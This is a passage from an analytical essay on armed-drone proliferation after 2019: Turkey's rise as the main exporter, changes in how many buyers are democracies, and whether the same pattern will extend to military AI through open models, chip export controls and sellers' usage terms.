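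Stohl also doubted that American companies would gain much, because China and Israel already dominated their markets and buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones outside Category I. The slow results after 2020 are consistent with this, although the implementation problems Karako complained about would also explain them. Saudi Arabia's request for over 100 Reapers is evidence against Stohl's view, because it shows that at least one rich buyer of Chinese drones still wanted large American ones.

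Supporters of exports argue that a government will respect human rights more with American drones, which come with conditions, than with Chinese ones, which come with few. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee in 2020, called the change "reckless" and expected it to put deadly weapons in the hands of human rights abusers. The war in Yemen supports his view. Saudi Arabia and the UAE carried out air strikes on civilian targets there, and the Stimson Center noted that American weapons sold to Saudi Arabia had caused significant civilian harm. If the conditions on those weapons did not prevent this, conditions on drones may not either. The American threat to withhold spare parts gives Washington leverage only if it is willing to carry out the threat against a partner.

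Karako thinks even the 2025 policy is far too timid. He wants Washington to replace the presumption of denial with a strong presumption of approval for close allies, to cover missiles as well as drones, and to help allies build factories. He thinks restraint has been self-defeating, because refused customers turned to China, while countries such as Turkey, South Korea and Israel developed their own industries. He says in CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025) that drones would still be sold under the restrictions that apply to fighter jets. His colleague Kari Bingen argues that foreign sales pay for research and keep smaller American companies from depending on a single government customer.

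The refused buyers support the first part of Karako's claim. The second part is weaker, at least for Israel, which was flying drones in the 1970s, before the MTCR existed. Karako also blames the MTCR for Ukraine having Turkish drones and not American ones in February 2022. Reuters gave a different reason why Ukraine still had no large American drones in 2025, which was that Washington feared Russia would capture the technology. That fear would remain even if the presumption of denial were dropped.

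Karako's proposal, like the scholars' middle path, would judge an export mainly by who is buying. But favouring allies is different from favouring democracies. Karako cites a bill in Congress that would end the presumption of denial for NATO members, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and "major non-NATO allies", an official American designation. Egypt and Jordan hold that designation, and both were among China's customers.

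## Does the pattern hold for later drones and for military AI?

The data in *Who's Prone to Drone?* stop in 2019, and no one appears to have repeated the analysis for later years. Armed drones have since spread faster. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* counted 48 states with armed MALE drones in March 2025, and its country-by-country list had reached 54 by November 2026. Kuwait, Croatia, Belgium and Malaysia are among the latest additions.

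The main seller has also changed, from China to Turkey. Of the 48 owners in March 2025, 23 had bought their first armed drones from Turkey, while Chinese exports had declined. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), compiled at a Washington think tank, shows that Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014 and that Turkey had overtaken China by 2021. From 2018 to September 2023, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65% of these sales, China 26% and the United States 8%. In *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025) write that Turkey has 65% of the entire military drone market. If that figure comes from the same data, their claim is too broad, because the 65% excludes unarmed drones and all sales by Israel and Iran.

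China is still selling drones. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received CH-4s in 2023, and Iraq has received the newer CH-5. In Africa, Small Wars Journal counts 587 Chinese drones in 20 countries, compared with 291 Turkish ones, though its figures seem to include unarmed models.

### Turkey's customers

Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its TB2 is too light for Category I, so the presumption of denial does not apply. A TB2 costs around $5 million, compared with an estimated $20 million for a Reaper, according to Crisis Group. Turkey also delivers quickly. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them that autumn in its war with Armenia. Baykar, which makes the TB2, exported $1.8 billion worth of drones in 2024, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to War on the Rocks.

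The newest owners are a more even mix of democracies and non-democracies than China's customers were. About 16 of the 54 states on the Drone Wars list seem to have had working armed drones by the end of 2019, which leaves 38 newcomers. By ordinary standards, 21 of these were plainly not democracies when they acquired the drones, including Mali, Rwanda and Qatar. Eleven plainly were, and six are arguable: Kenya, Malaysia, the Maldives, Niger, Serbia and Ukraine. The ratio of non-democracies to democracies among the newcomers is therefore between 1.2 and 2.5 to one, depending on how those six are classified. A similar count for 2011 to 2019 gave roughly 3.5 to one.

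This tally is crude because it does not adjust for terrorism, income or other factors that a statistical model would include. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, Turkey told United Nations investigators in 2023 that the TB2s in Somalia belonged to Turkish forces there. Even so, non-democracies probably still lead, but by less than before.

Turkish exports explain only part of why the gap closed. Drone Wars counts 24 countries that have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Judging by the country entries, between 15 and 19 of them were non-democracies, compared with nine of China's 11 first-time customers. The rest of the change came largely from Western Europe, where Italy, Spain, the Netherlands and Belgium have American drones and Germany has Israeli ones.

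Horowitz and colleagues attributed the earlier lead of non-democracies to the arrival of a new seller. Turkey's sales support the idea that a new seller changes who buys, but they weaken the narrower idea that non-democracies gain most. Poland, Romania, Croatia and Albania all bought TB2s, and none of them had bought armed drones from China. All four belong to NATO, as Turkey does, which probably made a Turkish purchase easier to defend at home and to fit into allied plans. If so, who the new seller is matters as much as its willingness to sell.

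However, demand also rose in the same years. CNAS credits part of Turkey's success to good press from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Poland signed its contract in June 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Romania's defence ministry asked parliament to approve a purchase in September 2022, after the invasion. Because a new seller and a new reason to buy appeared almost together, their effects are hard to separate, which is also a problem with the study's dividing line of 2011.

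The Western European cases fit poorly with an explanation based on supply. Germany agreed to procure armed drones in 2022 only after a long public debate about whether they were ethical and legal. The Netherlands already had unarmed Reapers when its parliament voted to arm them in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Domestic politics explains at least part of the delay in these countries. Some of democracies' lag before 2020 may therefore have come from weak demand rather than American export rules.

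### What sellers want, and what buyers do

Drone exporters often seek more than revenue. Five countries made 275 of the 294 recorded transfers of military drones from 2001 to 2023: Israel (34% of the total), the United States (28%), Turkey (14%), China (13%) and Iran (4%). After 83% of its drone sales, Turkey sold the same buyer electronic warfare equipment, at once or within three years, and after all of them it sold counter-drone systems. For China, the figures were 51% and 85%. Such packages tie a buyer to one supplier for maintenance, munitions and upgrades, though a later sale may reflect ties that already existed. The United States sold to a narrower group of buyers, with nearly half of its transfers going to NATO allies, and it rarely offered training or joint production.

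Whether the buyer was a democracy made no significant difference to these follow-on deals. This is consistent with the finding that non-democracies were more likely to acquire armed drones, because the follow-on figures cover only countries that had already bought some.

The study's finding about security threats fits much of what new owners have done since 2019. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger have used Turkish drones against insurgents. Kosovo bought Turkish TB2 drones while its relations with Serbia were tense, and Serbia then angrily cancelled its own plan to buy them.

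It is harder to judge whether states acquire drones for status. Djibouti showed two armed TB2s at its Independence Day parade in June 2022, which might suggest a purchase for prestige, but in February 2025 its military confirmed a drone strike on insurgents near the Ethiopian border. In *Droned In*, an undergraduate thesis, Hagan (2023) concluded that autocracies seek prestige through drones while democracies want to reduce casualties. Hagan also found that countries tend to import drones from politically similar states. Poland and Romania, which bought drones from Turkey, fit that finding poorly because many researchers no longer class Turkey as a democracy.

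### Cheaper drones and more makers

All these counts leave out one-way attack drones and small drones with improvised weapons, which are now used in much of the fighting in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre says that 118 nations have armed military drones, more than twice Drone Wars' total. Büyüksavaş cites a 2020 estimate of 102 countries with active military drone programmes, so the 118 may include states whose drones are small or unarmed.

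Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, explain why cheap, accurate weapons now spread so easily. During the Cold War and for some years afterwards, a state that wanted to find and precisely hit distant targets needed satellites or reconnaissance aircraft, guided weapons, something to carry them, and people trained to make everything work together. Few states could afford this. Since then manufacturing has improved, knowledge of precision guidance has spread, anyone can buy satellite services, and software can handle more of the tasks involved. Ukraine, whose economy ranks 57th in the world, can produce four million drones a year. The Houthis in Yemen use Iranian one-way drones and build their own versions.

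If an armed group can build a weapon, a foreign government's refusal to sell the finished product matters much less. The effect of regime type that Horowitz and colleagues attribute to Chinese supply should therefore be weaker for these one-way drones than for Reapers and Wing Loongs. This is an inference, since their study did not cover one-way drones. Governments can still restrict components, but SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* notes that no binding international agreement specifically covers armed drones and that existing export controls address only parts of the problem.

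### Horowitz's theory of adoption

Software is even easier to copy than drones, so military AI is a hard test for any argument based on who sells a technology. Neither *Who's Prone to Drone?* nor its authors' public summaries test how AI spreads. Horowitz addressed that question separately, using the theory from his earlier book on military innovation.

According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, the money and organisational change an innovation requires determine how fast it spreads and who gains from it. A weapon spreads slowly if each unit is expensive or if only militaries have a use for the technology. It also spreads slowly if it threatens what an armed force sees as its main job, or the standing of its leading officers. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was built around battleships and used carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American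 and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned carriers into floating airfields.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it can improve many different weapons and tasks. He describes two ways it might spread. If militaries can adapt commercial AI, companies around the world will copy one another's advances and no country will keep a lead for long. If the most useful systems have no civilian equivalent, as may be true of software that coordinates a battle, whoever develops them first could stay ahead for years.

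The need for organisational change could slow adoption in both cases. Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, was fairly easy to accept because it did not threaten any high-status job. Software that manages a battle would require new specialists, new promotion rules and perhaps fewer fighter pilots.

Drone buyers have sometimes avoided this problem by using foreign contractors to operate the drones. Turkish contractors may have flown Azerbaijan's TB2s in 2020, and contractors probably operate the Chinese and Turkish drones at a base held by the Libyan National Army. A supplier of military AI could send engineers in the same way, but it would find it harder to reform the buyer's officer corps.

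Horowitz expected almost every type of government to want military AI, for much the same reasons he and his co-authors gave for drones. If so, any large gap in acquisition between regime types would have to come from supply or from the capacity to adopt, though this inference is extrapolated from the drone case.

### Which militaries have adopted AI so far?

The best comparative data predate the current generation of AI. Kouakou and Szego (2024), in *Evaluating the integration of artificial intelligence technologies in defense activities*, measured how far 33 countries had integrated AI into defence from 1990 to 2020 and found the United States well ahead. They included only countries with defence industries, but much of the spread of armed drones has been to importers without them, such as Burkina Faso and the Maldives. The results are therefore a better guide to who develops military AI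 than to who might buy it.

Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to help prioritise targets and plan strikes. Russian forces in Ukraine have built narrower tools, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, and Groza calculates firing data for artillery.

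International rules have not kept pace with the adoption of military AI. About sixty countries endorsed each of the statements from the 2023 and 2024 summits on responsible military AI. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that only 35 endorsed the February 2026 statement, and that neither the United States nor China did.

### Can sellers withhold AI?

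A government can refuse to sell Reaper drones, but several leading AI developers publish their trained models as files that anyone can download. In early 2025, the Chinese state arms company Norinco unveiled a combat vehicle that runs on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese firm that releases its models openly. A government that Washington would never supply with armed drones can download the same models. The drone study covers no equivalent case, because no seller gave armed drones away to everyone at once.

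The hardware is easier to withhold. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a model, and Grantland and colleagues describe how American export controls have forced Chinese defence firms to use older ones. A finished algorithm still needs far less computing power to run than to train, as Horowitz noted in 2018, but today's largest models need expensive chips for both. Military data can also be scarce. Since 2025, Russia has collected drone video, telemetry and strike results on a large scale, and other countries can't simply download them.

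Export controls on chips might therefore slow the most advanced military AI but do little to limit image recognition or planning tools built on published models. This is a judgement about AI, and the drone study supports it by analogy at most.

### Is there a rival seller?

China was the alternative to the United States as a supplier of drones, and it could be for AI too. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes a Chinese effort that covers chips, data centres, models and applications. American allies also want alternatives. France, for example, has signed agreements for the French company Mistral to supply its armed forces with models, partly to depend less on foreign technology.

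Military AI need not repeat the drone pattern, which depended on one seller accepting buyers that another refused. Denmark and Myanmar can both download an openly released model, so open release could speed up the spread of military AI without favouring democracies or autocracies.

Chips are a closer parallel to drones. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) describes Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for chips and AI, as evidence that computing power is closely tied to politics. If Washington reserved the best chips for friendly governments and China later exported good ones with few conditions, refused buyers could turn to China, as the UAE and Iraq did for drones. China is not yet able to do this. Grantland and colleagues cite a Chinese aim to bring 70% of its chip supply chain into the country by 2028, and they consider the present shortage temporary. Neither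 the aim nor their prediction shows that China will have advanced chips to spare for export.

### Can a seller control how buyers use it?

Drone sellers have other means of control after delivery besides withholding spare parts. Turkish officials have said that exported drones carry GPS trackers and a "kill switch" to stop buyers from using them against Turkey's interests. Preventing such use is different from protecting civilians. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch reported significant civilian casualties from Burkina Faso's TB2 strikes, and by April the country had received at least two of the larger Akinci drones from Turkey.

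An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and cut off customers. Once a buyer runs a copy on its own computers, the company loses most of that power, and the user of a published model may have no contract with the developer. In this respect AI looks harder to control than drones, although that too is reasoning by comparison.

Even a seller with a contract can struggle to control how a buyer uses its product. The American company Anthropic forbids violent uses of its Claude models in its terms, according to Grantland and colleagues, yet the US military used Claude in its operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. How it used Claude is unconfirmed. In February 2026 Anthropic refused Pentagon demands to remove safeguards. According to CNAS (2026), the Pentagon believes it must have the most capable AI without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive,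 Dario Amodei, has warned about domestic mass surveillance and weapons that choose whom to kill. Export policy normally assumes that the seller's government sets the conditions and foreign buyers resist them. Here the government was the customer, and it objected to a private seller's conditions.

### Does military AI bring prestige?

Governments can show off armed drones in a parade, but not software. Horowitz pointed out that a Reaper flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as one flown by a remote pilot. If prestige depends on other states seeing the weapon, status-seeking governments should have less reason to want AI than drones.

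Governments seem to want a reputation for AI. In its 2017 national strategy, China aimed to lead the world in AI, and Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". A national AI company or a very large computer could raise a government's standing, as a squadron of drones does. No one has tested the link between status-seeking and AI the way Horowitz and colleagues tested it for armed drones.

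It would be difficult to test whether the pattern holds for military AI, because states can announce systems that barely work. Grantland and colleagues cite a Brookings assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature China's AI weapons are, or whether its forces have fielded the more autonomous ones.
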